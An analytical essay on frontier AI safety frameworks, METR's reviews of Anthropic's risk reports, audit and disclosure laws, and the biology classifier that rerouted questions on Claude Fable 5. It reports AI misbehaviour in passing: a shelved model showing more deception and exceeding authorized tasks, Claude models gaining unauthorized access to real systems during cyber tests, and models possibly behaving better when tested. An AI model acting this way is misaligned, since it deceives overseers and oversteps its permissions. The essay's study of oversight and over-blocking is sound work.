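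At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether to go ahead with a model. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors. Both must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the danger that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds what it considers acceptable, and it records its reasons with advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group.

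Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework follows much the same sequence, with thresholds called "critical capability levels". It covers misuse for weapons and cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, and models that might undermine human control.

### What the extinction argument contributes

A model can cross any of these thresholds without threatening everyone's life. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That is far more than the 50 deaths in OpenAI's legal framework, but far short of extinction. Both companies could keep their rules on biological weapons unchanged even if they deleted every reference to threats to humanity.

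The extinction argument matters more for Anthropic's thresholds on sabotage and automated research, which apply to models the company uses internally, even if it never sells them. Once AI can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers restrict what even their own chief executives can do with a model, and that they consider the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence of their own safety. Few companies would go that far to prevent an ordinary product failure, but such measures make sense if the alternative could be a permanent loss of control.

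But these are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them if other companies don't. OpenAI describes its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, except where they concern AI systems improving themselves. The frameworks are therefore firmer about misuse that could cause mass casualties than about loss of control, the danger most likely to end in extinction.

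### Stronger safeguards without proof of danger

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, the stronger safeguards its policy then required for models that could give significant help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could give such help, but it applied the protections because, unlike with its earlier models, it could not rule this out.

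Under its rules at the time, Anthropic could release a model if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if the company had put the stronger safeguards in place and completed a follow-up assessment. A model whose abilities were uncertain had to meet the second condition. OpenAI has likewise treated some models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence.

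Adding safeguards when a company cannot rule out a danger is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty about a mass-casualty attack, and it does not depend on anyone's estimate of the chance of extinction. But the number of dangers a company cannot rule out grows as models improve. Safeguards then accumulate whether or not the dangers are real, and users face restrictions because the tests are inconclusive. Better tests could reduce these restrictions, but only if the company is willing to remove a safeguard when the evidence is reassuring.

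Eight days before the release, Anthropic had also relaxed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protecting a model against theft by sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that biological misuse would require large numbers of people to reach an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated the safeguards than through theft by one of a few employees. The reasoning is plausible, but Anthropic is not tightly bound by a standard it can relax days before having to meet it.

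A smaller change in 2024 raised a similar issue. Anthropic admitted that it had completed a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and its new policy extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. The company deserves some credit for publishing a lapse that outsiders would probably never have discovered.

### The narrower promise to delay

Anthropic rewrote the policy in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what its rivals did. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for every frontier developer. Safeguards against known biological weapons are among the things Anthropic plans to do on its own, so they don't depend on what competitors do.

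The promise to delay powerful models does. It now covers only "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic itself concludes have crossed its threshold for automated AI research. What the company promises then depends on the competition:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay development and release until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
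| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | Delay until its own precautions match or exceed theirs |
| Competitors are close behind, and some may lack strong safeguards | No commitment to delay, though it "would strongly consider" pausing |

When Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite, it said that more than two years of experience had taught it about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. In the policy itself, Anthropic argues more specifically that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic accepts that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

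Critics see the change as a retreat. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, objected that the policy abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it cannot give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

The text supports Calvin's description. The situation in the table's last row is also the most likely one, because several companies are developing models of similar ability. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but it would have that freedom without any policy. A customer, employee or government that relied on the old commitment now has to trust the company's judgment.

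Anthropic's reasoning is strongest for extinction, because one careful company cannot prevent it alone. Withholding a dangerous model at least denies people who would misuse it one source of help, possibly the best one. So although people usually cite the risk of extinction as a reason for restraint, here it supports a weaker promise of restraint. That may be correct, but it also suits a company that wants to keep building.

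Anthropic revised its policy again in July 2026, this time changing the threshold for automated research. If AI made research dramatically faster but other factors, such as a shortage of computing power, slowed it by the same amount, the unchanged overall pace would not count as "dramatic acceleration", because Anthropic wanted to identify the start of runaway self-improvement. The threshold's other test, whether models could replace the company's research staff at a competitive cost, still applies.

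### When safety decisions cost the companies something

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general customers in April 2026, saying it first needed better safeguards. Amodei lists the delay among safety measures that he says were very costly to the company. Mowshowitz agrees that the measures had a substantial cost, but he thinks that other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them, including in ways that the public could not see.

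None of the Responsible Scaling Policy's four thresholds concerns cyberattacks, so the policy would not have required this delay because of them. If criminals had used the model to break into important systems, Anthropic could have faced lawsuits, government intervention and a ruined reputation. Those risks are strong reasons to hold a model back, even for a company that gave no thought to extinction.

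In August, OpenAI paused a large training run for a model that was not yet ready to sell, after a security incident in an internal test. The company disclosed the pause along with an overhaul of its safety controls, as its models were reaching the "Critical" level for cyber ability. Pausing training can set a company back more than delaying a release, because the company also falls behind on its next model. It also addresses a danger that filters on customer use cannot, since the incident happened inside the company.

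In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it may have lost few sales, although it had also paid to develop the shelved model.

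OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that a failed safety test can stop a launch there. It is weaker evidence that fear of extinction influenced the company, because a model that deceives users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. OpenAI stopped the model because of how it behaved, whereas most of the framework's thresholds concern what a model is able to do. With both Astra and Mythos Preview, the companies were more cautious than an outsider would expect from their published thresholds alone. This reflects well on the decisions, but it also makes the thresholds a poor guide to what a company will do next time.

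### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, is the outside group most involved in checking these judgments. It was also the first to propose responsible scaling policies, which OpenAI's framework also draws on, so it is partly assessing a system it helped invent.

Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The second, *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in August and covered an unreleased model as well as those on sale. It raised the company's estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developers did not intend.

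Anthropic rates the risk "low" because it believes that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that the misbehavior it already knows about would do little expected harm, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment. It adds that monitoring and other precautions would probably prevent a catastrophe in many of the remaining cases. The company acknowledges that it could be wrong, since models might recognize tests more often than it believes and behave better during them, or dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grow. The report includes Claude's review of the assessment, but that review is useful only to the extent that readers already trust Claude.

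Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, based mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

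The limits of this agreement matter because the models are becoming more capable. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to carry out serious sabotage, a more capable successor may not be safe. Under Anthropic's policy, early safety cases may rely heavily on limited ability, but later ones will need evidence about monitoring and the model's inclinations. METR found the report least convincing in those two areas.

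METR's October review was also limited. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the argument followed from the evidence and whether the public version left out something important, but they could not independently verify that the evidence was accurate or complete. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the publication process.

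METR had already disagreed with the company that gave it access. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported the claim. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside the participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Reviewing several companies can reveal shared weaknesses, but the assessment covered only a month, and internal models and safeguards change quickly.

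### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. He compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

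Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started work. Six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and was in early talks with others. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or was commercially sensitive. The evaluators would see that information and share their reasoned conclusions.

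Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasized that the company could not veto those conclusions, an improvement on the terms of the October review. Anthropic can still redact non-public information, but METR may disclose that it did so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low. But it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had revised its main threshold for automated research on July 8. The log of changes gives a technical reason, and the timing does not show that the company revised the threshold to avoid crossing it. Still, the timing is a reason for outsiders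 to compare a model with both the previous wording and the new one.

The evidence behind METR's companion assessment is much harder for the public to judge. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, especially if faster progress is itself dangerous, but the redactions also protect a commercial advantage. Much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so other experts who saw it might have reached a different view.

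Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the arrangement is inadequate. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He also considers METR too small for the task and notes that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. This last point is the most serious, because bank supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks. The November finding about the early-warning threshold is some evidence against the charge that METR simply approves whatever Anthropic does, but it cannot show how METR would act if a harsh verdict put its access at risk.

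Outside scrutiny can be useful even before the reviewers find anything. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests built by an evaluation partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic had found the incidents by searching about 141,000 records of model activity. In August, while assembling records for METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed. One of those records revealed a fourth incident, from January, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

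The company then widened its search to about 481 million records. An automated scan selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the search found no further case of similar or worse severity. Six evaluators each reading 100 of the selected records a day would need about 42 years to finish (9,200,000 ÷ 600 ÷ 365). Evaluators must therefore rely on samples or automated searches, and a search that uses the company's own model requires them to trust the system under investigation.

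### Auditors and disclosure laws

Other companies have also promised outside checks. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on September 29, 2026, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by the end of the month, a deadline Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies may choose auditors before they know those standards.

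An auditor with access to a company's records can establish whether it ran the tests it promised, whether the right people approved a release and whether a safeguard was switched on. The judgment that a model is safe enough is much harder to audit. Anthropic plans to commission an outside review roughly once a year of whether it follows the main procedures in its policy. The review will not cover whether the results were good. A company could fully pass such an audit even if it set a threshold far too high or blocked harmless questions without improving safety.

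State laws make some of the voluntary disclosures mandatory. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers, so the main penalty is likely to be bad publicity.

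Publication lets outsiders check whether a company keeps its promises and notice when it weakens them. It does not give them the underlying test results, and companies still choose much of what they promise. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to meet California's requirement and keeps the Preparedness Framework as a separate statement of its own approach. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework, which Calvin called weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy. He complained that the compliance framework has no binding provisions on the models Anthropic uses internally. Amodei again cited the need for flexibility. If Calvin is right, the rules on internal models, where loss of control is most likely to begin, are in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is harder for a state to enforce.

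A law signed in July 2026 makes Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits begin in 2028, and the companies will probably have released several more generations of models by then.

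## How Anthropic blocked biology questions on Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale on June 9, 2026, it sent most questions about biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. On earlier models it had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic said it went further because it feared that well-resourced groups would try to use its models for very risky biological research, and because the models had become better at practical scientific work. In one test, models of Fable 5's class predicted which genetic changes would still allow the outer shell of a virus to assemble. Gene therapy researchers need that skill, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

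Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company already treated the model as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons. Anthropic uses narrow classifiers to guard against that on all its recent frontier models. It added the broad block because of the higher threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, for new weapons. It concluded that the model fell short of this threshold, but called the judgment "much less clear" than for earlier models. It thought the model might already replace leading experts in a few areas. Both thresholds concern weapons that could cause catastrophic harm, and Anthropic did not cite human extinction in defending the block.

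Anthropic could instead have held Fable 5 back until it had a more precise filter, but it said in August that this would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Fewer than 5% of sessions at launch triggered any safeguard, so everyone, including the many customers who never ask about biology, would have waited for the benefit of a small minority. Biologists would have gained little, since they would have had to use Opus 4.8 in the meantime anyway.

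The 5% figure is a poor measure of how often biologists trigger a fallback, because it is an average over all users and covers all of Fable 5's classifiers, including those for cybersecurity. If 4 of every 100 sessions concerned biology and only those 4 triggered a fallback, the overall rate would be 4%, even though a biology teacher would trigger one in every biology session.

### How the classifier and the fallback work

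Anthropic uses a classifier, an AI system smaller than Fable 5, to check for restricted biology tasks and harmful answers. It trains the classifier on examples developed from a set of written rules, which it calls the classifier's constitution, describing what to allow and what to catch.

A classifier can block a harmless question (a false positive) or miss a dangerous one (a false negative). If Anthropic makes it more sensitive, it will miss fewer dangerous questions but block more harmless ones.

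Dangerous requests are hard to tell apart from legitimate ones in biology because much of the subject is dual use. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. People who want dangerous help can therefore present their requests as ordinary research.

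Anthropic therefore blocks some requests that it does not consider dangerous. It sorts requests into four groups: clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely harmless, and clearly harmless. The classifier is meant to catch the first two groups, but it also catches some very likely harmless requests, which fall within what Anthropic calls the safety margin. A student whose question falls within this margin gets a weaker model's answer even when the classifier is working as intended.

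When the classifier flags a question, Anthropic's own apps automatically switch to an Opus model. Developers who use Fable 5 through the API get a refusal by default, with a code giving the reason, but they can set up their software to have an Opus model answer instead.

Anthropic considers the fallback safe because the Opus model has less knowledge of dangerous biology. By August, Fable 5 was passing biology questions to a newer model, Claude Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* notes that Opus 5 answers biology and chemistry questions without any fallback of its own, because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in those fields. App users therefore lost Fable 5's additional ability but could still get help with biology. This makes the block less restrictive than a refusal, but an attacker also still gets whatever help Opus 5 provides.

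### Complaints and costs

AI researchers objected almost immediately. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash over Fable 5 rerouting questions about biological and chemical research even though Anthropic was promoting the model's strength in drug discovery. The excessive blocking became a running joke, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, with one observer saying that Fable 5 still wouldn't explain how babies are made. Some users reported that harmless requests had stopped their sessions partway through a task, which is a bigger problem than a slightly worse answer if the model has been working for hours.

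The safeguards also made it harder for outsiders to test the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that most evaluators used the programming interface, where a flagged question produced no answer. Others used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer, so an evaluator who didn't search the logs would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers.

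Professional life scientists probably lost the most. Anthropic reported that its protein designers had used Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. They found strong drug candidates for nine of the 14 proteins they targeted, and Anthropic was investigating those candidates further. Scientists elsewhere could not use Fable 5 for similar work.

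Blocking a tenfold speedup in design work would slow drug development as a whole by much less than tenfold. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that many aspects of speeding up drug development have more to do with policy and operational bottlenecks than with scientific ability. If a drug takes ten years to develop and three months of that go into designing the molecule, making the design work ten times faster would save about 2.7 months, or roughly 2% of the total. Missing out on that saving is still a real loss over many drugs and patients.

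### The August revision

On August 7, about two months after the launch, Anthropic announced a narrower biology classifier. The company had spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, with advice from internal and outside experts. It then produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research.

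In Anthropic's tests, the new version reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 could now help many more people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms or study biology, and give health professionals more support with clinical work. It still handed over questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

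Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version of the model in September, describes the improvement more narrowly than the company did in August. It says the safeguards fire 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, while the August description covered biology fallbacks in general. The newer wording makes it clearer who benefited, since a student or a nurse would have noticed a large change but a virologist almost none.

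Anthropic did not say in its August announcement how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell how much of the reduction came from more accurate classification and how much from accepting more risk. Anthropic says the classifier is better at distinguishing harmless requests from dual-use ones. If so, the change reduced safety little, if at all.

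The revision supports both sides of the dispute. Anthropic had promised at launch to narrow the block and did so fairly quickly, despite having to suspend access to the model for part of that time under a US export order. But if a rewrite lasting several weeks could remove most of the fallbacks, the original rules had caught many questions that posed no real danger. A company that expects to make such a correction could reduce the harm by writing detailed exceptions for schools and clinics before launch.

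### Why a good classifier still blocks so many harmless questions

Even a very accurate classifier will block far more harmless questions than dangerous ones if dangerous questions are rare. Imagine that people send 10 million biology requests, of which 10 are malicious. The classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones:

- **malicious requests stopped:** 10 × 0.99 = 9.9, or about 10
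- **harmless requests blocked:** 9,999,990 × 0.05 ≈ 500,000

The classifier blocks about 50,000 harmless requests for every malicious one. Cutting false positives by 85% reduces them from 500,000 to 75,000, or about 7,600 for every malicious request. It would block equal numbers of each only if it wrongly flagged about one harmless request in a million.

These numbers are invented, and the 5% rate is much lower than the rate when Fable 5 launched, when Anthropic was blocking almost all biology questions. If "almost all" meant 95%, the classifier would have blocked about 9.5 million harmless requests out of the same 10 million. An 85% reduction would still have left about 1.4 million blocked.

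Whether the block is worthwhile depends on how much it inconveniences the people blocked and how much harm it prevents, not just on the ratio of 50,000 to 1. Most of the people blocked get a somewhat weaker answer from another model. If each of the 500,000 lost one minute, the total would be about 8,300 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work. That would be a small loss if the block prevented an attack that killed thousands of people. The time would be wasted if none of the 10 malicious users could have carried out an attack even without the block, or if all of them could get the same help elsewhere.

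The example also treats each request in isolation, but an attacker who is blocked can rephrase the question and try again. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of succeeding, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, because a classifier that recognizes one version of a question will probably recognize similar versions. Repeated attempts may also expose the attacker, since Anthropic can look for them in the traffic it retains.

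However, one answer is rarely enough to make a weapon. Anthropic's biological tests focus on long projects with many steps, because an attacker can fail at any step. Getting dozens of restricted answers is much harder than getting one, so a classifier that sometimes fails could still disrupt such a project.

Small changes in the number of missed requests can also matter a great deal. If the revised classifier caught 98% of malicious requests instead of 99%, twice as many would get through, and the expected number in the example would rise from 0.1 to 0.2. Whether that increase outweighs the benefit of blocking 425,000 fewer questions depends on what the people behind the malicious requests could do with the answers.

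Some attackers would avoid the classifier altogether. In its August announcement, Anthropic cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. But the company had admitted in June that a determined and highly sophisticated state attacker could have a significant chance of getting at the model's unrestricted biological abilities, for example by stealing the model. It did not believe such states were making this a priority. Blocking questions is more useful against people who can't steal a model, while stopping a state depends much more on the company's security.

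### A vaccine project in Nigeria, and OpenAI's approach

One scientist's experience suggests how a restriction can send legitimate research elsewhere without stopping it. After the Nigerian government called for vaccines against Lassa fever, a viral disease that can be fatal, a researcher at a laboratory in the country asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI system, for help. The researcher wanted to base a vaccine on an epitope, a part of the virus that the immune system can recognize, and to choose it using the genetic diversity of the strains circulating in Nigeria.

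ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the request as sensitive and limited their help. DeepSeek helped with the design, and the researcher now plans to display the epitopes on the surface of a harmless virus that infects bacteria and test them as a vaccine. The researcher did not say which version of Claude was involved, so Fable 5's block may not have been responsible. There is no evidence yet that the vaccine will work.

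Even so, for this request the American companies' restrictions seem to have done little except send a vaccine researcher to a competitor, and an attacker could have switched just as easily.

OpenAI uses a somewhat different system. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it treated the model's reasoning version as having "High" biological capability. A fast classifier first checked whether a conversation concerned biology. If it did, a second AI system that was better at reasoning compared the answer with a list of biological threats and decided whether the user should see the answer. OpenAI also announced an access program that could give vetted life science and biodefense customers a less restricted version.

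After OpenAI's first check identifies a question as biology, the second lets the model answer if the question is an ordinary one. Fable 5's launch block worked more like OpenAI's first check alone, and the August revision brought it closer to both checks together. But Anthropic's fallback gives app users an answer from another model, while OpenAI's second check can withhold the answer entirely. The Nigerian researcher's difficulties with ChatGPT also suggest that a more selective filter can still block vaccine research.

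### Access for vetted biologists

A classifier has trouble with dual-use requests because a vaccine developer and a weapon maker may ask the same question. Trusted access addresses this by checking who is asking. If a company knows a request comes from a legitimate laboratory, it can answer questions it would refuse from a stranger.

In June Anthropic said that some biomedical researchers would be able to join such a program "in the coming weeks". It planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for a small number of them and keep the cybersecurity ones. By September it had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. Participants could use Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1. Their version had biology safeguards designed for professional research, although the June plan was to have none.

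In Anthropic's tests, nearly 50% of the proteins that Mythos 5.1 designed for 12 targets attached to their targets. The company says 10–15% is typical in protein design. Scientists who used the public version had to rely on an Opus model for this kind of work.

Access to Mythos 5.1 was initially limited to US organizations. Anthropic said it was working with the government to include others, at home and abroad, as quickly as possible. Until then, a Nigerian laboratory working on Lassa fever could not have joined the program. Identity checks also tend to favor large institutions, which can prove what they do more easily than students or small start-ups can. A vetted laboratory can still employ someone with bad intentions, so the program reduces but does not eliminate the need to judge each request.

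Concerns about confidentiality may deter some of those who qualify. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for 30 days by default, which could worry a drug company with an unpatented molecule. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a new system will let customers store this data on their own infrastructure. Until that system is ready, eligible cybersecurity customers who already have a zero-retention agreement with Anthropic can keep that agreement for Mythos 5.2.

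The current versions came out on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that Fable 5.2 still has strong biology safeguards and that organizations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through the program, which the company had recently expanded. Five months after the original launch, teachers and patients can ask Fable many more questions than before, but professional biologists still need approval to use the model's full abilities.

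The restrictions make little difference to some kinds of scientific work. On a test of AI agents doing scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards. But the test covers more than biology, so a small average difference could again hide a large one for biologists.

Falling back to Opus adds safety only if Opus is much less capable of dangerous biology than Fable. On a protein design test, Claude Opus 5.5, which is on general sale, scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. That is below Mythos 5.2's 85.1% but above the 79.1% scored by Mythos 5.1, whose biology abilities Anthropic had reserved for vetted organizations in September. The public gets Opus 5.5 with safeguards on, and protein design is only one of the skills needed to create a weapon. But as the Opus models improve, Anthropic will have to put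 stricter limits on them too, or explain why abilities it once restricted are now safe to sell to everyone.

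## Whether the biological risk claims are well grounded

Anthropic's case for its biology block depends on its claim that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", which it explained as capabilities the person could not find anywhere else. It wrote in August 2026 that its assessments showed this.

### An anonymous biologist's objections

The fullest criticism from within biology is *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post by an anonymous biologist on the Cremieux blog. It appeared in June 2026, while a US export order was keeping Fable 5 off the market. The biologist argued that Anthropic was making alarming claims about a field it did not understand, and feared that governments would respond with rules that slowed the search for new treatments.

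Readers cannot check the biologist's qualifications or employer. The post's sponsor, Mechanize, sells AI companies environments for training coding agents, so strict limits on AI development could reduce its sales. The biologist also takes part of the argument from two Mechanize essays. Readers therefore have good reason to check the claims, and can do so for most of them without knowing who wrote the post.

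The biologist argues that every technology is dual use, so the possibility of misuse cannot by itself justify special rules. In the biologist's view, anyone who wants such rules should have to show that AI's dangers are unusually large compared with its benefits. The biologist cites US controls on cryptography, which the government once classed as a munition, as an example of regulation that did not last.

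This is a reasonable standard for a law that would bind every company, but a company needs less proof to restrict its own product. Dual-use technologies also differ in how much harm a single misuse can do. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that biology deserves special attention partly because a virus could spread far beyond its first target. One of the biologist's examples is also badly chosen. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 lowered fares without making flying less safe, but it did so by ending federal control of fares and routes while leaving safety regulation in place.

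The biologist has a stronger case when asking for evidence that frontier models make mass murder easier than other technologies do. Uplift studies are meant to provide that evidence.

### Slow experiments and gradual progress

The biologist also thinks Anthropic overestimates what intelligence can achieve in biology. There are about 10<sup>60</sup> possible druglike molecules, and even a superhuman mind could not find the best one by reasoning alone, because it would need results from slow experiments on living things. Nobody could have built an MRI scanner in 1925, however much they spent on medical research, because the cooling plants, electronics and computers it needed did not exist. The biologist concludes that technology advances gradually and that society will have time to respond to new dangers.

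The point about experiments is largely correct. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls the gap between AI's computing abilities and physical laboratory work a "significant constraint". This slows down weapon makers as well as drug developers. But a drug developer must also discover a new molecule and spend years on trials to show regulators that it is safe and effective in people, while someone copying a known pathogen can skip both steps.

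The argument also weakens the biologist's complaint. If reasoning contributes little to biology, keeping the best reasoning model away from biologists does little harm. Yet the biologist believes frontier models could save millions of lives. If a model could help medicine that much despite slow experiments, it could also help someone doing harmful research.

A model that took three years to go from failing school chemistry to being able to organize the production of a nerve agent would end up just as dangerous as one that did so overnight, which is the case the biologist would worry about. Gradual progress gives people a warning, but only if someone is measuring it. Some of the progress has also been fast. On one test of virology troubleshooting, Claude went from below world-class experts to comfortably above them within a year.

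### Tests that outsiders cannot inspect

The biologist also objects that outsiders cannot see how Anthropic does its biological testing. The Fable 5 system card gives scores on several biological tests but not the questions, the exact settings or the model's answers. The biologist considers this unacceptable when a company uses the results to justify severe restrictions and to call for regulation.

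There are good reasons to keep some of this material secret. One test measures whether a model can get around the checks DNA suppliers use to stop dangerous orders, and successful answers would help an attacker. Publishing questions can also make a test less reliable, because later models may learn the answers in training.

Anthropic could let independent biologists examine the full tests and publish their conclusions, much as METR has done for Anthropic's claims about misalignment and automated research. Some outside organizations, including SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, already know what the tests contain because they helped develop them, but that also means they are not fully independent judges of the tests. SecureBio is also one of the evaluators Anthropic named in October, so it could end up reviewing conclusions drawn from tests it helped build.

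The biologist also doubts that a multiple-choice virology exam is a good measure of biological risk. Anthropic largely agrees, and wrote in 2025 that it needed to know more than how well a model did on a quiz. In the system card, Anthropic treated its automated tests as one indicator among several and relied heavily on exercises with human experts, which the biologist does not discuss.

### Errors in a public benchmark

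Because the risk tests are secret, the biologist examined a benchmark that Anthropic had made available. BioMysteryBench, released about two months earlier, measures how well models analyze biological data. The biologist reported several mistakes after a brief look:

- One question asks which human organ a dataset came from, but the genes are from a mouse.
- One answer identifies a bacterium as the source of contamination in a sample, but the sample's data match a fungus.
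- A question about a change in a genome has two equally correct ways to state the position, and the instructions do not say which to use.
- A question asks for a complete species name, but the official database gives a different name from the answer key.
- Two answer keys list the samples in suspiciously neat numerical order. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, gave different answers.

Anyone can get the dataset through a short application and check these claims. The first four are specific enough to be convincing if the descriptions are accurate. The last is weaker because Codex may have been wrong. The biologist admits that some of the criticisms could be mistaken and claims no professional expertise in the field. The post also doesn't give the share of questions with errors, so readers can't tell from it how far off the overall scores are.

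Anthropic did not use BioMysteryBench to judge whether Fable 5 was dangerous. A faulty answer key usually marks correct answers as wrong, so similar errors in a risk test would tend to make a model look less dangerous than it is. Still, the carelessness in this public benchmark is a reason not to accept secret tests on trust.

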